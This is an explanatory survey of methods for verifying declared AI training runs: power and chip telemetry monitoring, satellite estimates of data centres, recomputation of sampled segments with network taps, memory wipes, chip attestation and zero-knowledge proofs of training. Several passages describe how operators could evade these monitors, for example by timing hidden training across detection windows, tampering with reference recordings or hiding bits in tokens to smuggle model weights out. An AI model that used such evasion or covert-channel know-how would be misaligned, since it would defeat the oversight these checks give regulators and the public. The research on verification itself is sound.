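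They next tried to disguise training as inference, in 680 further recordings. They trained the program on three disguises at a time and tested it on the one left out. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the four disguises. The other disguise scattered brief updates to a small set of added weights through a long stretch of inference, and under it the program detected only 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent in the models with reported figures.

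An outside probe needs physical access to the machines, but chips already report their own power, temperature, memory use and similar readings, known as telemetry. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari tested whether these readings are enough to detect training. They recorded nine measurements from each chip every second, in 1,404 runs on nine chip models, for a total of about 117 chip-hours. Their program was 98.2 per cent accurate at separating training from everything else. It missed about 1 per cent of training and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work.

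Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then retrained the program to recognise them. The disguises hardest to detect came in the last round, when the evader could study the program itself. Because the program classified windows of at least five seconds, one trick was to train for four seconds across the boundary between two windows, so that training filled less than half of each. The program caught 43 to 87 per cent of training hidden by disguises of this kind that it had not yet been trained on. It caught at least 99.6 per cent when training was spread over several chips in one machine, and frontier training always uses many chips. But the operator controls the software that reports telemetry and could send false readings, so these results hold only if the hardware protects and signs the readings.

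Both programs learned from examples of cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The model was tiny by frontier standards, with 168 million parameters.

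The method depends on a reference recording that the operator hasn't tampered with. Kimpson found that adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely. An operator could therefore conceal that form by training for a minute and a half while the reference is being recorded. Testing the monitor with ordinary, undisguised training would not reveal the problem, because the monitor still flagged that kind.

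Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking at a site with 20,000 of them. The facility-level meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated would need to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Of the eight disguises they tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step was effective, hiding up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows. Over a day, the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs disguised this way.

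The disguise also made training less efficient. In small experiments, training took 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. If that held for the example run, it would take 168 to 319 days instead of 87, and would pass 10^26 FLOP. The simulation did not include batteries large enough to smooth out the site's power draw entirely. Such batteries would remove the pattern the detector relies on.

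### Computing that nobody declared

Meters and probes are useful only at data centres the verifier knows about. To find others, the verifier can look for physical traces. Scher considers chips and data centres the only inputs to AI research that leave notable traces. Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, and public records can reveal the power supply. TechSpot reports that the research group Epoch AI has used permits for natural gas turbines, land-use maps and aerial photographs to estimate the capacity of American sites.

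Epoch AI's study of a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), began with the cooling units on and around the buildings. Their type, size and number indicate how much heat they can remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside can use. The study excluded one of the campus's three zones because it had too few cooling units for modern AI chips. The remaining four buildings had a combined capacity of 286 megawatts.

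Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had the coloured "ghosts" that a satellite camera produces when something moves. Three of the four buildings seemed to be operating. Epoch AI also allowed for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent. Its site entry, *Huawei Horinger*, puts the power in use at 170 megawatts.

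No satellite can identify the chips inside. Cottier and Bye inferred from estimates of Huawei's sales that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, assuming four months between sale and installation. Together these have roughly the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

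If each H100-equivalent sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, Horinger could complete the example run in about three weeks, or 12 to 48 days across the interval. The estimate therefore shows that the site could train a model above the EU's higher threshold, but not whether anyone has done so. Its range is also far too wide to check a developer's figure to within 30 per cent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that comparing chips by operations per second is a simplification.

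Horinger was also easy to find, since Huawei did not hide it and an official ceremony marked the start of construction. The example cluster, at 28 megawatts, would probably be visible too if its owner did not try to hide it. Training spread over many sites is harder to detect. Public monitoring is also far from complete. When Epoch AI launched its database, the 13 large American sites in it held only about 15 per cent of the AI computing delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

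Verifiers can use chip sales to estimate how many chips are unaccounted for. By Epoch AI's count, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger held about 11 per cent of them in August. A verifier would have to find the rest to give a complete account. Sales records can also name the wrong holder, because buyers can use intermediaries. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, reached Huawei through a proxy company.

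## Recording a training run and recomputing parts of it

A power meter can show that a cluster was training for three months, but not which model it trained or on what data. To check that, a verifier can rerun one segment of the training from the weights at its start, using the same data, code and settings, and compare the result with the developer's record. Repeating a whole frontier run would take as much computing as the original, so the verifier repeats only a few segments, which the developer cannot predict.

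### Earlier attempts

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning. A developer would save checkpoints during training, along with a record of the data used between them, and a verifier would repeat some of the steps. Other researchers soon found ways to forge such a record. A dishonest developer could start from finished weights and construct checkpoints and data that passed verification without doing all the training, partly because the verifier had to accept small mismatches between its results and the record.

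Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to rules on large training runs in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they held, and the developer would later supply a "training transcript" that accounted for it. That year, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud also studied how to confirm that a transcript lists the real training data. One of their tests works because a model tends to predict a text better shortly after training on it. Such evidence is statistical, so a small change to the data could go unnoticed.

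Shavit's scheme needs chips that report accurately on their own activity. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper that Naci Cankaya of MIRI published in June 2026, rejects that approach for agreements between rival states. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips.

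Newer designs therefore put the recording equipment outside the AI chips. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that about 40 workshop participants mostly agreed on what to build first. The developer would declare its work, and the verifier would check it using devices added to the data centre and a separate cluster that can send out very little information.

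### From declaration to verdict

The developer first declares the work. For example, it could divide the 87-day run in the previous section into 10,000 segments of about 12.5 minutes each, and identify the starting and ending checkpoints, data, code, random numbers, chips and software for each segment.

Network taps record what passes through the data centre's cables. In the MIRI overview, each tap receives a copy of the light in an optical fibre and computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of every group of data packets. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash. The tap's circuits are fixed and do not interpret what they copy, which leaves an attacker little to exploit.

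The developer sends the hashes to the verifier and keeps the data. Each hash is a commitment, because any later change to the data would create a mismatch. A verifier could uncover a very short message by hashing every likely message and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess almost seven tokens of meaningful text this way in a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together.

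The verifier chooses segments at random only after it has the hashes. A developer that knew the choice in advance could run those segments honestly and falsify the others.

The developer then sends the data for the chosen segments to an isolated facility inside its own data centre. Computers there confirm that the data matches the hashes, rerun the declared work, and check whether it complied with the rules. The overview recommends at least three independent sets of computers: one the developer trusts, one the verifier trusts, and one from a third party. Every set receives the same inputs, and no verdict leaves the facility unless all the sets produce the same one. If they find no problem, the message to the verifier can be just a list of the hashes they checked.

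A developer that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check outright. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because the declaration may be false or the equipment may be faulty. They also investigate if the three sets of computers disagree, in which case the verifier receives no verdict.

Some rules require judgement to check. A program can easily confirm that a model is on an approved list, but determining whether a dataset teaches dangerous biology is harder. The overview suggests using AI inspectors inside the facility for such questions. They would have to resist text planted by the developer to mislead them, and how reliable they would be against a determined cheat is still an open research question.

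### How many segments to repeat

The verifier needs more checks to catch a smaller falsification. The table uses the sampling formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, for a run with 10,000 segments.

| Segments repeated | Share of the run's computing | Chance of a catch if 100 are false (1%) | If 10 are false (0.1%) | If one is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 3% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
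| 1,000 | 10% | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 30% | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |

For the 6 × 10^25 FLOP run, 300 checks would take about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A facility with 600 chips could do this work in 87 days if its chips ran as efficiently as the original 20,000, so the checks could keep pace with the training.

The formula does not include the total number of segments, so shorter segments reduce the share of the run that must be repeated. If the developer divided the same run into 100,000 segments, 3,000 checks would still have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a 0.1 per cent falsification, but would repeat only 3 per cent of the run. The developer would have to save 100,000 checkpoints instead of 10,000. At an assumed 7 terabytes each, they would take up 700 petabytes instead of 70. Cankaya and colleagues use a price of €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, at which the storage would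 cost about €12.5 million instead of €1.25 million. Both sums are small compared with the price of 20,000 AI chips.

Random checks work well for claims that could be untrue only if the developer had falsified a large part of the record. A developer that falsified 0.1 per cent of the segments could hide about 6 × 10^22 operations, which is less than the EU's lower threshold. A 26 per cent chance of detecting such a falsification may therefore be good enough for a limit on training compute.

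The method is much weaker at checking a claim that something was absent from training. Suppose the developer trained on a forbidden document in one segment and left that document out of the record. With 300 checks, the verifier has a 3 per cent chance of choosing that segment. Even if it does, the document may have changed the weights so little that the mismatch looks like a rounding error.

The overview relies partly on deterrence. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to escape detection every time, and may not accept a 26 per cent risk of exposure if exposure would be very damaging. The verifier can also return to old hashes with better software if the developer still has the data, so a cheat would have to anticipate future methods of detection.

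### Why an honest rerun may not match

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504, and then 1, gives 1. But if the computer adds −65,504 and 1 first, it gets −65,503, which the format cannot store. It rounds this to −65,504, so the total is 0.

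AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and the software. Badash and colleagues describe a short calculation whose correct answer is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 gives 0.0020 and its L40S gives 0.

In a language model, a tiny difference can change one token and then every token after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model set to always choose the most likely token received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. During training, differences carry over from step to step because each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

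One solution is to accept a result that is close enough. *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (2025) proposes separate error limits for different operations in a model. DiFR instead checks the tokens a model produces.

To choose a token, a language model gives every candidate a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. If the verifier uses the same random numbers, it should nearly always pick the same token as the developer, and Karvonen and colleagues found that it did so more than 98 per cent of the time. When the two choices differ, DiFR measures the gap:

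gap = (*s*_v + *T* × *g*_v) − (*s*_d + *T* × *g*_d)

Here *s* is the model's score for a token, *g* is the noise, and *T* is a setting that controls how much the noise matters. The letter v marks the verifier's choice and d the developer's. If the verifier's token totals 14.20 and the developer's token totals 14.19, rounding could easily explain the gap. If the developer's token totals 11.20, the developer probably used a different model or different settings. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on honest runs.

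Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. One shortcut was storing each weight in 4 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run. DiFR could distinguish this from honest work almost perfectly after 300 tokens. A subtler shortcut, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The threshold depends on which differences the verifier accepts as honest. When the honest examples for the largest model came from several types of chip, DiFR could not reliably detect a slight increase in *T*. It could reliably detect the increase when both sides used the same chips and software.

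A second version of DiFR compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and can detect the 4-bit shortcut from two tokens. However, it cannot show that the model wrote the text, because a developer could take text from anywhere, run it through the right model and record the internal values.

DiFR checks inference, so it could help verify the parts of training in which a model generates text, such as trial answers for reinforcement learning. It requires access to the model's weights, which the isolated facility would have. It does not check how the developer then updated the weights.

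Any tolerance also leaves a developer some room to cheat. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a developer could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token even when the verifier reruns the computation with the same random numbers. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the developer controls every output and the chips only run inference.

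### Reruns that match exactly

The leak would largely disappear if the rerun could match the original bit for bit. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that this is often possible without changing the developer's software. On rented Nvidia chips, repeated runs gave identical results as long as the chip type, software, number format and division of work between chips stayed the same. Two different chips of the same type also produced identical results.

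The exception was some software for compressed models that lets parallel additions finish in any order. The developer would have to avoid that software and log how many requests a chip processed together, since that number can change the order of the additions. Most of the other details stay fixed while the model runs, so the log needs only one extra number for each pass through the model.

The verifier does not need the same type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and used it for a full pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. This shows that exact reruns are possible, but Cankaya has not yet optimised the program for speed. Another option is software that always adds numbers in the same order. One version reduced the work a chip could do by about 20 per cent, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal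 overhead for its own.

Methods for rerunning training exactly are less advanced. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, from 2024, proposes that an auditor train the whole model again. If the auditor's final weights differ from the developer's, the auditor and developer compare checkpoints halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 10,000 checkpoints, they need about 14 comparisons to find the segment where the runs first differ. But the auditor has to repeat the entire run, and the developer has to keep a log of rounding decisions, which Badash and colleagues say takes a lot of storage.

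Their own program, Hawkeye, doesn't need such a log. It works out how a type of chip rounds and adds, then reproduces the chip's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. Matrix multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in training and inference, and Hawkeye reproduced large ones exactly in every test. A full training run also includes other operations and constant exchanges between thousands of chips, and the verifier would have to reproduce the order of those calculations too.

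### What each side has to trust

The developer worries that the verifier will use the monitoring equipment to steal secrets, and the verifier worries that the developer will send data around the taps. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway device would sit where traffic enters and leaves the data centre. It addresses both concerns without needing a processor that both sides trust. The table covers the device's main parts and the rerun facility described in the MIRI overview.

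| Part | What it does | Why the developer can accept it | Why the verifier can accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre splitter | Copies the light in a cable | It contains no electronics, and the developer can examine it under a microscope | The verifier can examine it too |
| Hashing device | Turns traffic into hashes | The developer computes the same hashes and sees everything the device sends | The verifier trusts its own device |
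| Retiming device | Delays the hashes so that their timing carries no hidden message | The developer controls it | The verifier compares the hashes before and after |
| Random-number devices | Produce the values that overwrite free fields in the traffic | The developer supplies half of the randomness | The verifier supplies the other half |
| Rerun computers | Repeat the chosen work | The developer checks every output before it leaves | The verifier has its own set |

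The gateway needs random numbers because ordinary internet traffic offers many places to hide a message. Some fields in a packet's header can take almost any value. Someone who chooses between port 5000 and port 5001 when opening a connection can send one hidden bit with each choice. At 1,000 connections a second, this is about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway overwrites such fields with random values. Each side supplies half of the randomness and commits to its half before seeing the other's, so neither can steer the result. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.

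The reruns need powerful AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to certify as free of tampering. In the overview, a much simpler controller gives these chips the inputs but withholds the developer's claimed result. Without access to that result, a tampered chip can match it only by doing the calculation.

Both sides still have to trust the physical security. Guards, cameras and random inspections must ensure that every cable passes through a tap and that nobody swaps the equipment. Inspectors would come from different backgrounds and watch one another, since either side might try to recruit an inspector.

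### Estimated costs and open problems

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needs of a data centre with 100,000 chips that serves customers at full speed. Over a year, the developer would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic, and the verifier about 200 petabytes of hashes. Hard drives for the developer's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. The estimate assumes a very wasteful way of sending and hashing text, so the real figure could be far lower.

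The MIRI overview sets targets for a complete system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has yet shown that a full system can meet these targets. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the gateway and simulated part of it in software, but have not built it. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They point out that other researchers have already cleaned traffic at that speed with specialised equipment.

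A bigger problem for training claims is that the gateway is designed for inference. It monitors incoming prompts and outgoing answers, but most training traffic stays inside the data centre, where chips constantly exchange updates to the weights. The overview describes two ways to monitor this traffic. The verifier could treat the whole training cluster as one sealed unit and tap only its outside connections, or tap the internal networks. Those networks carry so much data that the taps would probably have to copy only random samples of it. Engineers are still studying whether taps can split the light in such fast connections without disrupting them.

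Even a gateway that monitors only traffic entering and leaving the data centre would make secret training less useful. To benefit from the new weights, the developer would have to send them out of the building or use them to answer requests, and reruns of the declared work would not reproduce that traffic. But the design does not limit hidden messages coming into the data centre, so an operator could send instructions or data to a hidden job.

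Messages can also bypass the cables, for example as radio signals or small variations in the power supply. The overview considers it realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The rerun facility needs stricter protection because it contains the verifier's computers alongside the developer's secrets, and even a few leaked bits could matter. A computer there could leak one bit through a deliberate failure, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many failures to tolerate.

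They would also have to decide what a mismatch means. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and a cheat could blame any failed check on such an accident. The overview calls for tests to learn what ordinary faults look like. Like Baker and colleagues, it also calls for investigations that become more intrusive in stages. It leaves the details of both to others.

### Wiping the memory

Taps and reruns could still miss data that stays inside a machine, such as the weights of a partly trained secret model. To remove it, a verifier could have the developer fill all of the machine's memory with new data and prove that no room is left. A secret run would then lose its progress unless the developer had saved it elsewhere.

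Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes the engineering firm's first tests. The machine starts with a number from the verifier and calculates a long series of values, each depending on earlier ones, until they fill its memory. The verifier then asks for values from random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer, which is long enough to look up a stored value but too short to recalculate a missing one. In the firm's test, the processor could do about 40,900 of the necessary calculations in a millisecond, and the method ensured that recreating a missing value would take at least 65,536.

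Amodo Design first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then ran tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and scaled up the results to estimate times for one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system. Wiping the tray's working memory would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its disks would take more than 24 hours, because the test drive slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and needed more than an hour and a half to fill one terabyte. These figures come from a corrected analysis, because the first version left out part of the security requirement.

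Wiping a machine weekly would take up about 0.4 per cent of its time if each wipe took 43 minutes, and 14 per cent, well above the overview's cost target, if each took 24 hours. Amodo Design plans to test whether filling several disks at once is faster, and asks whether data centres could keep their disks outside the machines that need wiping.

The verifier also has to wipe all connected machines at the same time, or the developer could move the data from one to another. In principle, timing can reveal such a transfer, because data takes longer to arrive from a neighbouring server than from a machine's own memory. But the difference is only one or two millionths of a second, and according to the overview, there was no known demonstration as of June 2026 that a network probe could detect it.

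## Signed reports from chips and mathematical proofs of training

To have part of a training run repeated, a developer must send its data and weights to a guarded facility. Two other methods would avoid that. In attestation, a chip signs a report stating which hardware and software are running. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer proves mathematically that it carried out a computation as declared, without revealing anything else about it. Chips capable of attestation are already on sale, though rival states could not safely rely on them. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof for a frontier training run.

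### How a chip reports what it is running

Attestation depends on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. Businesses use these environments to keep their data secret from the cloud company that rents them the machine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how the process runs on Nvidia's H100:

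1. Built-in key. The manufacturer burns a unique secret key into each chip, and Nvidia issues a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine.
2. Measured start-up. The chip first runs code that nobody can change. Each piece of built-in software, or firmware, must carry a valid Nvidia signature before the chip will run it. The chip also takes fingerprints of its firmware and combines them with its secret key to produce a second key for signing reports.
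3. Signed report. The chip fills in 64 records containing fingerprints of its firmware and settings, and signs them.
4. Comparison. The verifier traces the signature through a chain of five certificates to Nvidia's own and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then downloads Nvidia's list of approved fingerprints. If one fingerprint in the report differs from the list, the chip fails the check.

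The H100's report doesn't cover the training program, so the computer's main processor has to supply that evidence. *C8s* (2026) explains that the processor's report includes a fingerprint of the operating system and of the program that the operator loaded. Together, the two reports show that a genuine AI chip in an approved state is working with a processor that started a particular program.

Signed reports from chips do not show that the developer used no other chips. If it obtained valid reports from all 20,000 chips in the 87-day run from the earlier sections, but trained a second model on another 10,000 chips that it never mentioned, every report would still be true.

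The reports also do not show that the program is safe. A matching fingerprint shows only that the program is the one the verifier expected, so someone must first read the code and decide that it is acceptable. The fingerprint also describes the software as it was at start-up, so it might not change if an attacker later exploited a flaw in the software.

The reports include a count of operations only if the approved program keeps one. In principle, a jointly approved program of the kind Harack proposes could run inside the sealed environment and add up the training compute or search the data for forbidden documents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such uses but classifies them as needing more research.

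That paper, from April 2026, described the main limitation as sealed environments working on only one AI chip at a time. Newer chips have removed this limit within a single machine. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters on eight linked B200 chips. With the protection on, each training step took 11 to 13 per cent longer in two tests and 24 per cent longer in a third that used 8-bit numbers. The delay came entirely from encrypting the traffic between chips. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company and have an interest in low figures, but they compared the same machine with the protection on and off.

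The 20,000-chip cluster would need 2,500 such machines. The protection prevents AI chips in different machines from exchanging data directly, so the data travels more slowly through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training. Even without that delay, a 12 per cent slowdown would add about ten days to the 87-day run.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

A valid signature shows that whoever signed the report had the right key, so the verifier has to trust the chip's designer, its factory and the holder of the keys. A dishonest designer could build in a hidden way to report false fingerprints. A dishonest factory could keep copies of the secret keys, and anyone who obtained them could forge reports from those chips. Nvidia also signs the firmware and publishes the approved fingerprints, so if it approved a dishonest version, the verifier would still see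 a match.

Outsiders can examine only part of the design, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from patents, open-source drivers and their own experiments. When they scanned an H100's control registers from outside the sealed environment, the protection hid almost all of them. However, 1,042 still returned values, and no public document explains what each of those registers does.

A company that rents chips may trust Nvidia's signed reports, because Nvidia would risk its business by deceiving customers. Governments have more reason to worry. If China wanted to check an American data centre that uses Nvidia chips, it would have to rely on an American company that Washington might be able to pressure. American inspectors at a Chinese data centre would have the same problem with Huawei's chips. If the Chinese data centre used Nvidia chips, Nvidia would control the signing keys, but the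 operator would have physical access to the chips for years and could try to tamper with them.

The designers of these environments generally do not try to stop sophisticated physical attacks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects ordinary companies to attack mainly the software, which existing protections can largely handle. A state could attack the chips themselves, but it could hardly attack thousands of them one by one. The paper treats a backdoor inserted by a state during design or manufacture as a greater threat, because every chip from that production run would contain it. It recommends chips that show evidence of tampering, since tamper-proof chips are unrealistic.

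*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers. It concludes that attestation alone is unlikely to be enough against a state that controls the data centre, and suggests adding outside measurements, such as power readings, that don't depend on the chips' reports.

### Which hardware mechanisms exist

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some have more than one rating because a basic version exists but a secure one does not. The table shows the mechanisms most relevant to training claims.

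| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' usage and billing records; power monitoring; software that recognises training on cooperative clusters; physical inspections |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries; identity checks on cloud customers; locating chips by how quickly they answer a signal; attestation for commercial use |
| Needs research and development | On-chip compute meters; attestation of training workloads; attestation secure against a state; proofs of training; chips that stop working without a renewed licence |
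| Speculative | Training that can start only when several parties sign; chips that cannot join large clusters without permission |

A domestic regulator could do much of its work with mechanisms that are deployable now, while a treaty between rivals would rely more heavily on those that still need research. The paper warns that the opportunity to build these mechanisms into chips may not last, because it depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips.

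An on-chip meter would count a chip's operations directly, so regulators would no longer have to estimate them from the size of the model or the number of chips. The paper compares three designs:

- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops. On an H100, 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up about half a per cent of the chip's 80 billion transistors.
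- A separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure, which monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole meter.
- The performance counters that an H100 already contains. They would be the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, because Nvidia designed them for finding faults and not for resisting an owner who wants to change them.

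The paper suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules where companies cooperate, and the enclosed processor for international agreements. It cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure mechanisms of this kind, and another 4 years to get them into enough chips. If work began at the end of 2026, meters would become widespread sometime between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034, though chips sold without them could still train models.

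Even a perfect meter would not find undeclared chips or settle the disputes over which operations count.

### How a zero-knowledge proof of training works

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The developer produces the proof on its own machines, and the verifier checks it without seeing the data or weights. The proof's security depends on mathematical problems believed to be too hard for a cheat to solve.

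The developer first commits to its dataset, starting weights and training procedure by publishing fingerprints of them. It can later prove that a particular value belongs to one of the fingerprinted records without revealing the rest.

It then proves each update to the weights. In the simplest kind of training, an update is

w_new = w_old − η × g

where w stands for the weights, g is the gradient (how much the error would change if each weight increased slightly) and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. The developer has to prove that it calculated g from the committed weights and data, and that it then adjusted the weights correctly.

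To prove that a calculation was done correctly, software turns it into a very large set of equations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main techniques. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum, which a method called sumcheck checks in rounds. In every round the verifier sends a random number, the developer answers with a short formula, and the number of remaining terms halves. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a developer that began with a false total would almost certainly fail one of them. For functions that are awkward to write as additions and multiplications, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs.

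Finally, software combines the proofs of all the updates. The weights at the end of each update must match those at the start of the next, so the developer can't replace the model halfway through. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), four chips took about nine minutes to combine 10,000 such proofs into a single 2.6-megabyte proof.

Unlike recomputing a random sample, a complete proof would cover every update and allow only committed data, so a developer could not train on even one undeclared document. A second proof could show that a search of all that data found nothing forbidden. But neither proof would reveal a separate run that the developer had not declared.

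The proof software also has to be correct. Xia and colleagues worked with a modified public version of zkLLM, a program for proving inference, in which someone could change the weights and still pass the check.

### What the proofs cost

When Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) published *zkDL*, an early proof of neural-network training, they knew of no existing method that could handle networks with a million parameters. Later systems handle much larger models, mostly by proving less. The table gives each system's published proving time. The Kaizen figures come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and the VeriLoRA figures come from Xia and colleagues.

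| System | Year | Parameters | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 2024 | 10.1 million | One full training update | 882 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | 2025 | Not reported | One fine-tuning update | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 2026 | 13 billion | One fine-tuning update | 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 2026 | 13 billion | One test of a finished model | 131 seconds |

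The two fine-tuning systems train only a small set of added weights and leave the model's original weights unchanged, so there is much less to prove than in a pretraining run. Even so, VeriLoRA's developers report that proving an update takes about 1,000 times as long as making it. When Xia and colleagues tested the software on a model with 7 billion parameters, proving took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long, depending on the length of the text. If proving took 1,000 times as long as training, the 20,000 chips in the example would need about 240 years to prove their 87-day run.

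Proofs are slow to produce partly because AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic, while the proofs require exact arithmetic, often with much larger numbers. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value. One fine-tuning update of a 7-billion-parameter model involves about 2.9 terabytes of these values, so to run on a single chip, the software has to work through the model one layer at a time. Checking a finished proof is much quicker, taking 130 milliseconds for Kaizen and about 40 seconds in the longest VeriLoRA test on the 7-billion-parameter model.

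zkLLMPoT avoids proving the training. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Because the auditor chooses the texts afterwards, the developer can't train the model to pass that particular test. The cost doesn't depend on how long training lasted, but the proof also gives no evidence of how much computing or what data went into the model. The 131 seconds is a sum of separately measured parts, since Liang and colleagues did not time one complete proof.

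### The 2026 proposal for frontier pretraining

Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that such figures result from how researchers have designed the proofs so far, not from a fundamental limit. Peigné-Lefebvre works at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris, and the other two work at Sorbonne University.

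Existing proof systems translate a model into exact arithmetic before proving anything, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. They also try to prove every operation. The proposed system would check the chips' own arithmetic, including the rounding, and would prove only a random sample of the operations.

The developer would publish fingerprints of its training procedure, dataset and starting weights before the run. An auditor would then choose random items from the dataset, and the developer would prove one full update on them, which ties the declared training to work that real chips can do. During the run, the chips would fingerprint six intermediate results in every layer of the model at every update. Network taps, or network cards that sign their own reports, would separately fingerprint the traffic between machines.

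The auditor could challenge any update and choose which values to check. The developer would repeat the calculation on its own chips and feed the results into the proof software, which would check that they match the earlier fingerprints and that the arithmetic is right. Each proof would also add to a running total of training compute, and the software could not produce a valid proof once the total passed the declared limit.

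By default, the auditor would check 4,605 random values in each large multiplication. If 1 per cent of the values were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about 1 in 10^20. If only 0.01 per cent were wrong, the chance would be about 63 per cent. Sampling reduces the computation needed to prove an update by a factor of roughly 100,000, which accounts for most of the difference from earlier estimates. However, it loses the complete coverage that would make a full proof so useful for claims about missing data. The result resembles recomputation, but it relies on a proof instead of a guarded facility.

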